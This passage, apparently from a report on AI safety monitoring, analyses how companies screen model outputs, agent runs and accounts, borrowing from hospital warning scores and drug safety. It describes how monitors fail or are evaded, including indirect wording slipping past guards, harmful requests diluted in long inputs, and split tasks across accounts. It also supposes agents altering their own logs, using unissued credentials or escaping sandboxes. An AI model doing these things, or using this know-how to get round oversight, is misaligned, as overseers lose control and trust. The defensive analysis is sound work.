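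| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor per day | 220 | 307 | +40% |
| Adverse outcomes detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 | +3% |
| Share of adverse outcomes detected | 93.6% | 96.3% | +2.7 points |

Using the total alone took about 74 calls for each outcome detected, while adding the single-sign rule took almost 1,000 extra calls for each additional outcome. Sicker patients have more observations taken, so the researchers also repeated the analysis with one random set of observations per stay. In that analysis, the rule increased the workload by 51% and raised detection from 70.5% to 75.2%.

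Jarvis and colleagues understandably call the extra work disproportionate, but the 3% figure compares the new detections with a number of detections that was already high. The rule looks better when measured against the misses, which it cuts from 6.4% of adverse outcomes to 3.7%, a fall of about two-fifths. In that hospital, 87 extra calls a day would have detected one more patient in danger about every 11 days. Whether that is worth it depends on what the doctors would otherwise have been doing and how often an early call saves the patient.

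The rule added so little for two reasons. First, the points for an extreme reading also count towards the total, and a very ill patient usually has other abnormal readings that bring the total to 5 anyway. Second, the cut-offs for 3 points were not extreme enough. A total of 5 carried about four times the risk of a total of 3 that came from one measurement. Only a temperature of 35.0°C or below indicated a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only of cardiac arrest.

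The study may understate the danger of a single extreme reading. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and they may have worried more about one extreme reading than about several slightly abnormal ones. If patients with one extreme reading were treated sooner as a result, fewer of them would have died or collapsed. The data also came from a single hospital.

Jarvis and colleagues suggest either setting more extreme cut-offs or observing these patients more often without calling a doctor. The Royal College of Physicians chose something close to the second option. Its *Chart 4* (2017) still requires hourly observations for a score of 3 on a single measurement, and the nurse tells the ward's medical team, who decide whether to escalate. For a total of 5, the nurse informs the team immediately and requests an urgent assessment. When a warning sign matters but has too many harmless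 causes to justify an urgent call to the security team, an AI company could similarly guarantee that someone looks at the item.

*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* reports that a system based on single signs outperformed NEWS, and attributes this partly to a lower activation threshold. But a lower threshold would catch more patients under either system, so the result favours single signs only if they also do better when both systems trigger the same number of calls.

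### A depression form and a list of drug reactions

The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire with nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The ninth asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. According to *The PHQ-9* (2002), most symptoms count towards a diagnosis of major depression only if the patient has had them on more than half the days, but these thoughts count if they are present at all.

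That is a rule for diagnosis, but clinicians commonly apply the same idea to risk and ask further questions after any answer other than "not at all" to the question about suicidal thoughts. The total score alone would miss this risk in someone who reports suicidal thoughts on several days and no other symptom, because that person scores 1 out of 27, in the lowest severity band.

A negative answer is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Some people who later attempt suicide have answered "not at all", so a clinician who has other reasons for concern should keep asking. Similarly, if an exchange shows none of the mandatory signs, an AI company should treat that as almost no evidence that the exchange is safe. In the running example, an exchange without the sign is still 60% as likely to be dangerous as the average exchange.

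Drug regulators use a longer list. They receive too many reports of suspected side effects to read each one closely, so they calculate whether an event appears more often in reports about one medicine than in reports about all the others. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends that assessors also see every report of a "designated medical event", whatever the statistics show. When one of these events happens, a medicine is usually the cause, so even one report is a reason for concern, before there are enough reports to show a statistical pattern.

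The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes the list as a safety net rather than a comprehensive list. The agency leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, because a report of one is weak evidence against any particular drug.

The seriousness of an event has no clear connection to the probability that a medicine caused it, and the European Medicines Agency warns in its guideline that giving priority to every report of a death may produce many false positives. Similarly, an AI screen that escalated every conversation mentioning a nerve agent would mostly collect harmless ones, such as students asking for help with history homework.

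### When an extra rule pays for itself

An extra sign is worth its cost when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the false reviews it creates:

D × (1 − R) × m × C_FN > H × q × C_FP

If a miss costs $5 million and a review costs $5, as assumed earlier, escalating every output that shows the warning sign in the running example prevents about $29 million of expected harm a day for $250 of reviewers' time.

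A small study, *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), appears to show the opposite. It compared ways of combining two monitors on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. In the hypothetical setting, a company uses a language model to draft customer replies, and the model sometimes confuses two people's names. One monitor reads the model's activations, and the other is a hand-written rule that parses the sentence. A missed error costs $50, checking a correct draft costs $0.42, and 2% of drafts contain an error.

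With no monitor, errors would cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries. The activation monitor alone reduced the cost to $8.96. The OR rule, which flags a draft when either monitor does, cost more than that, but only in comparison with a monitor that already caught 99% of errors. The single monitor remained the cheapest at error rates from 0.5% to 10%, but the OR rule was cheaper at 20%.

The inequality explains most of this. Losses of $8.96 remained per 1,000 queries, so a second monitor could save no more than that. Munigety assumed that the hand-written rule would fail on 5% of queries. If those failures were flags on correct drafts, checking them would cost about $21. At a 20% error rate, the remaining misses would cost about $90 and the false flags about $17, so the second monitor could pay for itself by catching a fifth of what the first one missed.

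The study also concludes that the worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the better it is to flag a draft only when both monitors agree. This is harder to accept, because the study's own cost formula implies the opposite. The worse a miss is, the more false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one.

The customer-service setting leaves most questions about screening for grave harms unanswered. A miss there is treated as 119 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with a million times in the running example. Errors are 2,000 times more common, and the second monitor fails on one query in 20, whereas the mandatory sign appears in one harmless exchange in 200,000. Nobody was trying to evade the monitors. Munigety says that the costs assigned to misses and false alarms are assumptions and that only the method should carry over to other systems.

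When misses are very costly, the cost rule is too permissive, as it was for the threshold. Suppose the sign in the running example appeared in 5% of harmless exchanges. Reviewers would then receive half a million harmless exchanges a day, at a cost of $2.5 million. That is still far less than the $29 million of harm prevented, so the sign would satisfy the inequality. The real limit on the list is therefore the review budget.

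### What belongs on the list

Reviewers spend their time on mandatory signs before anything else, so a company needs a reason to include each one. Five criteria seem sensible, and a sign should do reasonably well on all of them.

The sign should first of all point to harm that is grave or hard to reverse, because the company is giving up its usual freedom to ignore weak evidence. Severity isn't enough without a high likelihood ratio, as reports of deaths show.

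The likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears in dangerous exchanges with how often it appears in harmless ones. The rate in harmless exchanges is easy to measure. A company can check a day's traffic for a proposed sign, without triggering reviews, and count the matches. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the count is close to the number of false reviews the sign would cause, and nobody has to label anything. If the average is 50 a day, one day's count will usually fall between about 36 and 64. The rate in dangerous exchanges is harder to know, and companies have to estimate it from past incidents and red-team tests, which may not resemble the next real case.

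A warning sign that triggers mandatory escalation should be quick to verify. For example, a reviewer can check a network log in seconds to see whether an agent connected to an outside server. Whether a user seems to have bad intentions is a judgement, and a company that makes escalation mandatory on that basis is just adding a second classifier with an unknown error rate.

To test whether the sign is independent of the score, the company can check how many of the dangerous exchanges that the score missed contain the sign. It will rarely have many to check. If four out of ten known misses contain the sign, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so recall in the running example could be between 87% and 96%. This test is still better than assuming independence, and it will usually reveal a sign that only repeats what the score already measures.

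The last criterion is a named response, meaning the company has decided in advance who acts on the sign, what they do and how soon. Hospital experience suggests that the response matters at least as much as detection. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that systematic reviews and randomized trials have found no clear clinical benefit from early warning scores, even though the scores predict deterioration. It argues that an alert must give staff information they don't already have and can act on. A sign isn't ready for the list if nobody can describe what should happen when it appears.

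### Candidates for AI outputs and agent actions

No public data show how often the signs below appear in harmless traffic, so this assessment rests on reasoning alone.

| Sign | Common harmless causes | How to verify it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named target with a stated plan for violence | Fiction, news, history, victims describing threats against them | A person reads the conversation | Trained reviewer reads it the same day, or at once if the plan is imminent |
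| Network access from an isolated environment | Faulty configuration, automatic software updates | Compare network logs with the environment's rules | Cut the connection, pause the run, call the security team |
| Use of credentials that nobody granted | Shared test accounts, permission that a user gave in conversation | Compare the credential with those issued for the task | Pause the run, revoke the credential |
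| Altered logs of the agent's own actions | Routine clean-up, full disks | Compare with a copy that the agent can't change | Preserve the copy, stop the run, examine earlier steps |

A named target with a stated plan is certainly severe, but it's the weakest of the four on the other criteria. Novelists name victims and describe plans, and so do frightened people asking for help. Software can find names, but only a reader or a capable model can tell a threat from a story. The sign probably also overlaps with the score, because a classifier for violence should rate a detailed threat highly. It would add most in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation in which one short message contains the threat. It still deserves a place on the list, as long as reviewers are prepared for many false positives. (Whether to tell the police is a separate decision with its own criteria.)

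The agent signs are better candidates because they concern permissions. A company decides in advance what an agent may connect to and which passwords it may use, so a program can check each action against that decision without inferring intent. These signs may also be fairly independent of a score based on text. A command that downloads a file looks ordinary, and a monitor that reads only the agent's reasoning and commands may be unable to detect that the computer was not supposed to have a network connection.

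Network access from an isolated environment should trigger mandatory escalation only when the connection succeeds. A successful connection means that either the isolation is broken or the agent has found a way around it, and the company needs to know in both cases. Failed attempts are often just an agent trying to install a missing software package, and if every one paged the security team, the team would soon stop answering. Failed attempts could still raise the score, particularly when an agent keeps trying new routes after a refusal.

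Suppose an agent repairing a billing program finds another team's database password in a configuration file and logs in with it. It may have thought the password was part of the task, or it may have been looking for a way past a restriction, and the log would look the same. Pausing the agent is justified either way, because it has gained access that nobody approved. Checking for credentials the agent wasn't issued works only if the company keeps an accurate record of which ones it has issued for each task, and many companies probably don't.

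Altered logs are the strongest candidate for mandatory escalation. An agent that edits the record of its own actions undermines the other checks, because the monitor may then be scoring the edited record. A low score is therefore not reassuring, and there is a good case for escalating anyway. To keep false positives manageable, the company can limit this warning sign to records of the agent's own actions, excluding the ordinary log files that programs routinely rotate and delete.

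For the agent signs, it makes sense to pause the agent before investigating. OpenAI's rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary already works this way. A wrongful pause in an internal test wastes some computing time. It could be much more disruptive for a customer whose agent is halfway through moving a database, so a company may want to reserve the automatic pause for signs with very few harmless causes.

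### How mandatory lists fail

Mandatory lists tend to grow because adding a sign after an incident is an easy way to show that the company has responded, and anyone who removes a sign risks being blamed for the next miss. In the running example, the cascade leaves about 714 of the company's 1,000 daily reviews free. If each sign triggers 50 false alarms a day, 14 signs would use nearly all of those reviews, and each additional sign would delay other reviews.

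Each sign added to the list also helps less than the one before. If every sign appears independently in 40% of dangerous exchanges, the first adds 5.8 catches a day, the fifth adds 0.75 and the tenth adds 0.06, each for the same 50 false reviews. By then reviewers are reading hundreds of harmless exchanges a day because of the list, and they may start to dismiss its flags out of habit, in which case a flagged exchange is no longer guaranteed a careful review.

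A fixed limit on the number of false reviews from the whole list would help, since anyone proposing a new sign would have to show that it deserves some of those reviews more than an existing sign does. The European Medicines Agency recommends reviewing its list periodically in the light of experience, and measuring the performance of each component of a detection system as well as the whole. The company should track how many dangerous items each mandatory sign has caught that the score missed. Even the tenth sign above should produce about five such catches in three months. If a sign causes 50 false reviews a day and has produced no such catches in that time, the company should narrow it or drop it. A sign that has never appeared can stay, because it takes up none of the reviewers' time.

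Definitions can also be too narrow. A rule that requires a person's full name would miss a threat against everyone on the night shift. A rule about stolen passwords might not cover an agent that copies a login token, which gives the same access. Drug regulators also have this problem, because doctors describe the same reaction in different words. The agency's guideline treats two terms as synonyms if a person reporting a case couldn't reliably choose between them, and allows assessors to combine them. An AI company could similarly define its warning signs by what happened ("the agent used access that nobody gave it") rather than by the method used.

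Attackers will avoid a narrow warning sign once they know about it. Signs in text are especially easy to avoid because wording is easy to change. Signs tied to a step the attack requires stay useful longer. For example, an agent can't send data out of an isolated environment without making some kind of connection.

Designers sometimes try to reduce false positives by requiring several signs at once. If two independent signs each appear in 40% of dangerous exchanges, requiring both catches only 16% of those exchanges, while requiring either one catches 64%. Doctors long identified severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, partly by requiring at least two signs of widespread inflammation. The Royal College of Physicians cites research in which that requirement excluded 12% of otherwise similar patients. The criteria also flagged many patients without sepsis, because 47% of patients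 on ordinary wards developed the signs at some point.

One such rule requires both a named target and a stated plan. If 60% of dangerous conversations name a target, 50% state a plan, and the two are unrelated, only 30% do both. Requiring both for mandatory review may still be right, because each sign alone is so common in harmless conversations. But the company should then let each sign raise the score separately, so that a detailed plan against an unnamed person still has a chance of being flagged.

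No list of warning signs covers dangers that its writers didn't foresee. The College similarly objects to hospital systems that rely only on extreme readings. A patient can reach a NEWS total of 12, above the emergency level of 7, without any extreme reading, because five moderately abnormal readings add up to 10 points and the need for extra oxygen adds two more. An agent run could similarly have many slightly odd steps but none that matches a sign on the list. Such cases are the main reason to keep the score even when the list is good.

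Hospitals rely on staff to catch cases that both the score and the list miss. The College requires a nurse or doctor who thinks the score understates a patient's condition to escalate the case to someone more senior. AI companies could adopt the same rule and let any reviewer or engineer escalate an item by hand without showing that it matches a sign on the list.

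## Screening long conversations, agent runs and accounts

An agent's run can have hundreds of steps, and a screen that scores each step separately can flag a harmless run by mistake at any of them. A small false positive rate per step can therefore become a large one per run.

### How errors add up over a run

If the screen falsely flags each harmless step with probability f, and its errors on different steps are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless run of n steps at least once is

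1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per step, a harmless 200-step run has an 18% chance of a false flag. If the 10 million daily exchanges in the running example were steps in 50,000 such runs, the screen would flag about 9,000 harmless runs a day. Reviewers would have about as many cases as before, though each would take longer to read. Users would be much worse off if every flag paused the run, because almost one in five harmless runs would stop partway through.

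To limit false flags to 0.1% of whole runs, the company would need a rate of about 0.0005% per step, which is 200 times lower. A threshold that strict would probably miss many more dangerous steps.

Errors within a run are rarely independent, because the steps share a subject and often much of the same text. If the screen made the same decision on every step of a run, it would flag only 0.1% of harmless runs. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. For example, suppose 1% of runs involve security work, and the screen falsely flags 10% of the steps in those runs and none in any others. The average rate is still 0.1% per step, but only 1% of harmless runs are flagged, with about 20 flags each.

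The 18% figure is close to the worst case, because the chance of a false flag in a 200-step run can't exceed 200 × 0.1%, or 20%, whatever the correlation between steps. By the same calculation, a limit of 0.0005% per step always keeps the chance per run to 0.1% or less, but it is stricter than necessary when false flags are concentrated in a few runs.

Calibrating on whole runs is better. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest score in each run of a calibration set and sets the threshold on those maxima, which already reflect any correlation between steps. The method predicts whether an agent will reach a wrong answer, but the same procedure works for detecting dangerous outputs. The 3,000 or so harmless examples needed to certify a 0.1% limit are then whole runs. These must be independent of one another, but the steps within a run can be correlated.

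Correlation also affects misses. If a dangerous run contains five dangerous steps and the screen has a 50% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 97% of the time when the misses are independent. If the same disguise covers all five steps, so that the screen catches either all of them or none, it catches the run only half the time.

### Combining the scores in a sequence

A screen can also combine the scores of many steps, or of many tokens in a text, before comparing them with a threshold. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, there are four common ways to do this:

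- The mean is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.
- The maximum is the largest single score.
- The moving average is aₜ = α × sₜ + (1 − α) × aₜ₋₁, starting from a₀ = 0. Recent scores count most, and the screen uses the highest value that aₜ reaches.
- The maximum of rolling means is the highest average over any w consecutive scores.

The invented runs below have 100 steps each, and an ordinary step scores 0.1. The moving average uses α = 0.5, and the rolling mean covers five steps.

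| Run | Mean | Maximum | Highest moving average | Highest rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one stray score of 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Harmless, on a sensitive subject, with 0.2 at every step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dangerous, with five steps in a row at 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dangerous, with 0.5 at every fifth step | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

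The mean ranks the harmless run on a sensitive subject highest. It also dilutes a short dangerous burst, so in a run of 1,000 steps the same five steps at 0.7 would raise the mean only from 0.1 to 0.103. The maximum picks up the burst but ranks the run with the stray score above it. The moving average and the rolling mean both rank the burst first, the rolling mean by a wider margin. None of the four ranks the run with scattered suspicious steps above both harmless runs.

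This is why Anthropic smooths its probe's scores. Harmful content should score high over many neighbouring tokens, not just one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages the scores over 16 tokens during training. In deployment it uses a moving average, which requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

They combine smoothing with a change to the training objective. Their labels cover whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that harmless opening a middling score. The new objective therefore gives more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest. The probe let through the most attacks with neither change, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. The researchers had cut their test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about much longer inputs.

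### Why probes fail on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues studied this problem in their work on Gemini. They hid harmful cyber requests among large amounts of ordinary code and built harmless prompts in a similar way, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They set the thresholds on short prompts only. Their results show how much depends on the way a probe combines its scores:

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
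|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Mean with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest rolling mean with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Mean with learned weights, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two rows give the most direct comparison because both use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way. The mean missed 13.7% of short attacks but almost every long one. A harmful request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt makes up only one in 9,000 of the tokens averaged. The moving average found nearly all the long attacks but also flagged many harmless prompts, as one would expect, because a million tokens offer far more chances for a stray high score than the short prompts used to set the threshold.

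The rolling mean largely avoids both problems. It averages over windows of ten tokens, so one odd token can't easily dominate, and it uses only the highest window average, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't dilute the signal. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the activations from long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory.

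Long conversations remain difficult even for the rolling mean. The probe missed 26% of attacks in which the user moved from innocent questions to malicious ones over several turns, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. Its ten-token window is probably too short to capture a danger that only becomes clear over several turns. The moving average missed 5.4% of these conversations, but it flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations built to resemble them.

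### A false alarm limit for the whole sequence

Schirmer and colleagues define the risk of a false alarm over an entire sequence instead of a single step. Their scores measure safety, so a low score is the warning sign. For a threshold λ, the risk is

R(λ) = P(sₜ < λ at some step t | the sequence is safe)

One low score anywhere in a safe sequence counts as a false alarm, so a limit on R already accounts for how errors accumulate.

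To set λ, the company takes n safe sequences with known labels and counts how many would trigger an alarm at each possible threshold. If it wants to keep the risk within a limit ε on average, it chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(number of false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 safe conversations and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The stricter guarantee described earlier allows fewer false alarms, so screening under it catches fewer unsafe sequences.

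The researchers tested both versions on three kinds of sequence. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker Mistral model solved mathematics problems step by step while another model scored each step. The second consisted of conversations in which testers had tried to make a model misbehave. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored these turn by turn. The third, FineHarm, consists of single exchanges, which a classifier trained for the purpose scored token by token.

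False alarms stayed within the chosen limits in all three tests. Recall depended mostly on the quality of the scores. It was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the testers' conversations, where the classifier had not been trained to judge unfinished conversations. On the Mistral mathematics problems, replacing the scoring model with a cheaper measure, Mistral's confidence in its own words, reduced recall at a 30% false alarm limit from over 90% to about 50%.

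A 30% limit is far too loose for screening live traffic. The procedure also works for a limit of 0.1%, but the comparison covered limits from 5% to 50%, so it gives little idea of how much recall would remain at 0.1%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the formal version of the earlier assumption that future traffic resembles the calibration pool. Ordinary product development can break this assumption by making runs longer. Suppose a company calibrates a monitor to flag 1% of harmless 20-step runs, and its agents then start taking on 200-step tasks. If errors are independent across steps, the monitor will flag almost 10% of harmless runs, even if individual steps look the same as before. It would be sensible to recalibrate whenever typical run lengths change, or to set separate limits for short and long runs.

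### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose failed logins appear in 20% of the steps in dangerous runs and 10% of the steps in harmless ones. A single failed login is weak evidence that a run is dangerous, and flagging every run that contains one would flag nearly every run. But if failed logins keep appearing in one step in five, the evidence builds up, and a sequential test can measure it.

The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observations so far would be in a dangerous run and in a harmless one:

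Mₜ = P(observations up to step t | dangerous) / P(observations up to step t | harmless)

If steps are independent, M is a running product that starts at 1. Each failed login multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.10, or 2, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89. M is about 1.25 after five steps with one failure, and about 9 after 50 steps with ten failures.

To flag at most 0.1% of harmless runs, the company can flag a run when M reaches 1 / 0.001, or 1,000. In harmless runs, M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the game lasts. The company can therefore use the same threshold for runs of any length without false alarms accumulating beyond 0.1%. A dangerous run reaches 1,000 after about 160 steps on average, so most, but far from all, dangerous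 200-step runs would be flagged.

If one run in 100,000 were dangerous, a run that had just reached the threshold would have only about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

Real scores depend on earlier steps, so multiplying their separate ratios would count the same evidence several times. Sadhuka and colleagues instead train a simple classifier for each step number. It uses all the scores up to that step to estimate the probability that the run will fail. Bayes' rule then converts this probability into a likelihood ratio. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the threshold of 1,000 no longer guarantees a 0.1% limit, and setting the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful calibration run is safer. In Sadhuka and colleagues' tests on six datasets, the method had better recall than the alternatives. When Schirmer and colleagues compared it with a single threshold on the raw scores,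 neither was consistently better at finding failures, but the single threshold found them earlier, which is a good reason to try it first.

The likelihood-ratio test is slow to flag an agent that behaves well for a long time before it goes wrong. After 200 harmless steps, M in the login example is typically below one in 1,000. If the agent then turned dangerous, M would take about 320 more steps to reach the threshold, because the new evidence would first have to offset the evidence from the harmless steps.

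CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. It adds the logarithm of each step's likelihood ratio:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(P(observation | dangerous) / P(observation | harmless)))

The screen flags the run when S reaches a threshold h. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM to a model's reasoning steps, defines S equivalently as the strongest evidence over all possible starting points. In the login example, a failure adds 0.69 and any other step subtracts 0.12. With h at 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, an agent that turns dangerous after 200 good steps reaches the threshold in about 160 more steps or slightly fewer, instead of 320.

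However, CUSUM loses the fixed limit on false flags. S starts over each time it returns to zero, so it will eventually cross any threshold in a long enough harmless run. With h at 6.9, the theory guarantees only that false flags are at least 1,000 harmless steps apart on average. For long runs, the company should raise h or set it from the highest value of S in each harmless calibration run.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect jailbreaks that develop over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score into log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds up what remains. Removing CUSUM raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, but it also raised recall from 88.7% to 93.8% and made warnings come earlier. Much of the reduction in false positives may therefore come from stricter flagging, and a higher threshold without CUSUM might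 have had a similar effect. The conversations averaged only about five turns, which left little time for weak evidence to build up.

A CUSUM rule may also fail when a company moves it to another model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used such rules to detect falling answer quality in long dialogues. Rules developed on GPT-4o mini detected the decline in 6 of 18 dialogues with one other model and in 1 of 18 with another. In some dialogues, quality began to fall at the first turn, so there was no normal period for a baseline. A monitor for dangerous behaviour that uses the first steps of each run as its baseline would have the same difficulty with an agent that misbehaves from the start.

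### Flagging a run in time

A screen that adds up evidence may flag an agent too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a flag as timely only if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sends a phishing email, collects passwords and mails them to an attacker at message 68. A flag on the first message would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to protect the passwords.

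The median time available was ten messages when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, but only two when a harmful instruction arrived through a tool, for instance in an email the agent had read. A test that takes 160 steps to reach a decision would be too slow in either case. Sequential tests are better suited to slow, repeated misconduct, so a company still needs checks on individual actions that could do immediate damage.

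The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. On the split tasks, the monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95, but every monitor did poorly at raising its first flag within the window. A language model wrote the agents' replies and many of the tool results, so the timing may differ in real runs. Still, a company that counts any flag as a success will overestimate how much harm its monitor can prevent.

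### Scoring accounts

A company can also judge an account by its history, which helps when the same person makes many dangerous requests. Suppose the running example has 500,000 accounts, each sending 20 exchanges a day. Over a year, a harmless account would have a 99.9% chance of at least one false flag, so a company that investigated every flagged account would end up investigating nearly all of them.

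Counting flags over a month works much better. A harmless account gets 0.6 false flags a month on average. If the flags are independent, about 0.04% of harmless accounts, or 200, will get five or more. With 90% recall and independent misses, an account that makes ten dangerous requests in a month will almost certainly reach five. If 300 such accounts sent all of the month's 3,000 dangerous exchanges, 60% of the accounts with five or more flags would be dangerous, compared with 0.9% of flagged exchanges.

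The rule depends heavily on those assumptions. If 3,000 different people each made one dangerous request, it would catch almost none of them, so the company still has to review individual exchanges. False flags also cluster on certain accounts, as they do in certain runs. A toxicologist whose work triggers a false flag on 2% of exchanges would collect about 12 a month. If 1% of accounts belonged to such specialists, they would fill the queue, and fewer than 6% of the accounts in it would be dangerous. Recording the result of each review would help keep the same harmless work from counting against a person repeatedly.

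### Harm spread over requests, accounts and agents

Flag counts don't help when none of the requests looks suspicious. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtain remote jobs under false identities. They ask for a cover letter or help with an interview question, as honest applicants do, and the fraud is visible only when the requests are viewed together. According to the study, a company therefore has to look for misuse across separate conversations.

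*TwinGate* (2026) cites evidence that screens without memory also flag complicated but legitimate work, presumably because a single step can look suspicious without the reasons for it.

One remedy, proposed in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), is a classifier that retrieves similar queries from other sessions and judges them together with the new query. This can reveal a pattern that no single conversation contains. But similar queries may come from different people. Thousands of students may ask related questions in the week before an exam, and a classifier that treated those questions as one project could mistake ordinary coursework for a plot.

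How well any such method works depends on which requests the company can link. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, show that reading each request better can't make up for missing links, because the requests may be the same ones that honest users send. If the company fails to link requests that belong together, it misses the harm, but linking requests from unrelated people may make innocent users look dangerous.

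Banned users who open new accounts cause a simpler form of this problem, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account illustrates. The new account starts with a clean record unless the company links it to the banned one. Shared payment details or devices can suggest a link, but families and workplaces share them too. A suspected match therefore seems a better reason for closer monitoring than for an automatic ban.

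Agents should be easier to link than accounts, because whoever launches them can record which ones belong to the same task. That record matters because agents can coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared message board, and each agent's run might look harmless while the group does something dangerous. A screen for groups could combine the agents' actions into one timeline and check it for signs that require escalation, such as one agent using a password that only another was allowed to have.

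Errors add up across agents as well. If the screen flags only 0.1% of harmless runs, a group of 1,000 harmless agents has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming errors are independent. Pausing the whole group for every flag would stop most large groups at some point. The company could instead pause the flagged agent and check the others it had contact with. It would then pause the whole group only for a sign that makes escalation mandatory or for flags on several connected agents.

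### The privacy cost of histories

To judge an account over months, a company has to keep records for months, and nearly all of them describe people who have done nothing wrong. If the company also searches across accounts, one person's conversation may affect how it treats a stranger. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy. People who can't or won't prove who they are, perhaps for good reasons, may lose access to the service.

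A company can intrude less on users' privacy by keeping less data. For the monthly count, it needs only the date and type of each flag and the result of any review, and it can delete those after the month ends. But to detect a task split into innocent-looking requests, none of which raises a flag, it would have to keep the text or a detailed summary of ordinary conversations. It could limit this to a few subjects, such as work with dangerous pathogens, where the possible harm is grave enough to justify the intrusion.

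If the company deletes text early, reviewers can't go back to the conversation that explains a flag, and the company can't run an improved classifier on old exchanges. Keeping the text of flagged exchanges longer than the rest is a reasonable compromise. In the running example, that means keeping about 0.1% of traffic longer, although more than 99% of those exchanges would still be harmless.

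## Finding and counting the dangerous outputs a screen misses

With both automated checks and the mandatory sign, the screen in the running example sends reviewers about 341 exchanges a day. About 91 of them are dangerous, and the screen misses about nine others. The company can't learn how many it misses from its review queue, because reviewers examine only what the screen flags. If there were 1,000 dangerous exchanges a day instead of 100 and the screen caught only 9%, reviewers would confirm about the same number.

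Companies therefore measure recall on test examples whose labels they already know, and the result depends on which examples they choose.

### Recall on the requests that the model answers

Karne shows how much the choice can matter. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and worded each in three ways (indirect, direct and blunt) that differ only in how plainly they state the aim. Two language models checked this for every request, and two people checked a sample of 100.

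Karne then collected eight replies to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in at least one softer form. For 86% of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful when judged against the original request, so the model wasn't just answering a milder question.

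Softer wording had the opposite effect on the monitors. Karne tested four text guards (classifiers that read only the request), each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Recall on indirect requests the model refused | Recall on indirect requests the model answered | Missed, out of 344 newly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
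| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

A company that tested Llama Guard 3 on blunt requests would report a recall of 94%, but the guard's recall is 4% on the indirect requests that the model answers. Across the four guards, recall was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on refused indirect requests as on answered ones.

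Catching a request the model would have refused anyway can provide useful evidence about an account, particularly if the same person later finds a wording that works. Karne argues that catching such requests adds nothing, but that is right only for blocking.

The base rate in the running example is meant to count dangerous outputs. Suppose, though, that the company had measured its first classifier's 90% recall on requests the model refuses. If the classifier had Qwen3Guard's ratio of 2.1, its recall on requests the model answers would be about 43%, and it would miss 57 dangerous exchanges a day instead of ten.

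At any one level of wording, the guards may catch refused requests more often than answered ones because the refused requests are more serious. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and in each category the guards together still caught refused requests more often, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity may also vary within a category, so it could still explain part of the gap.

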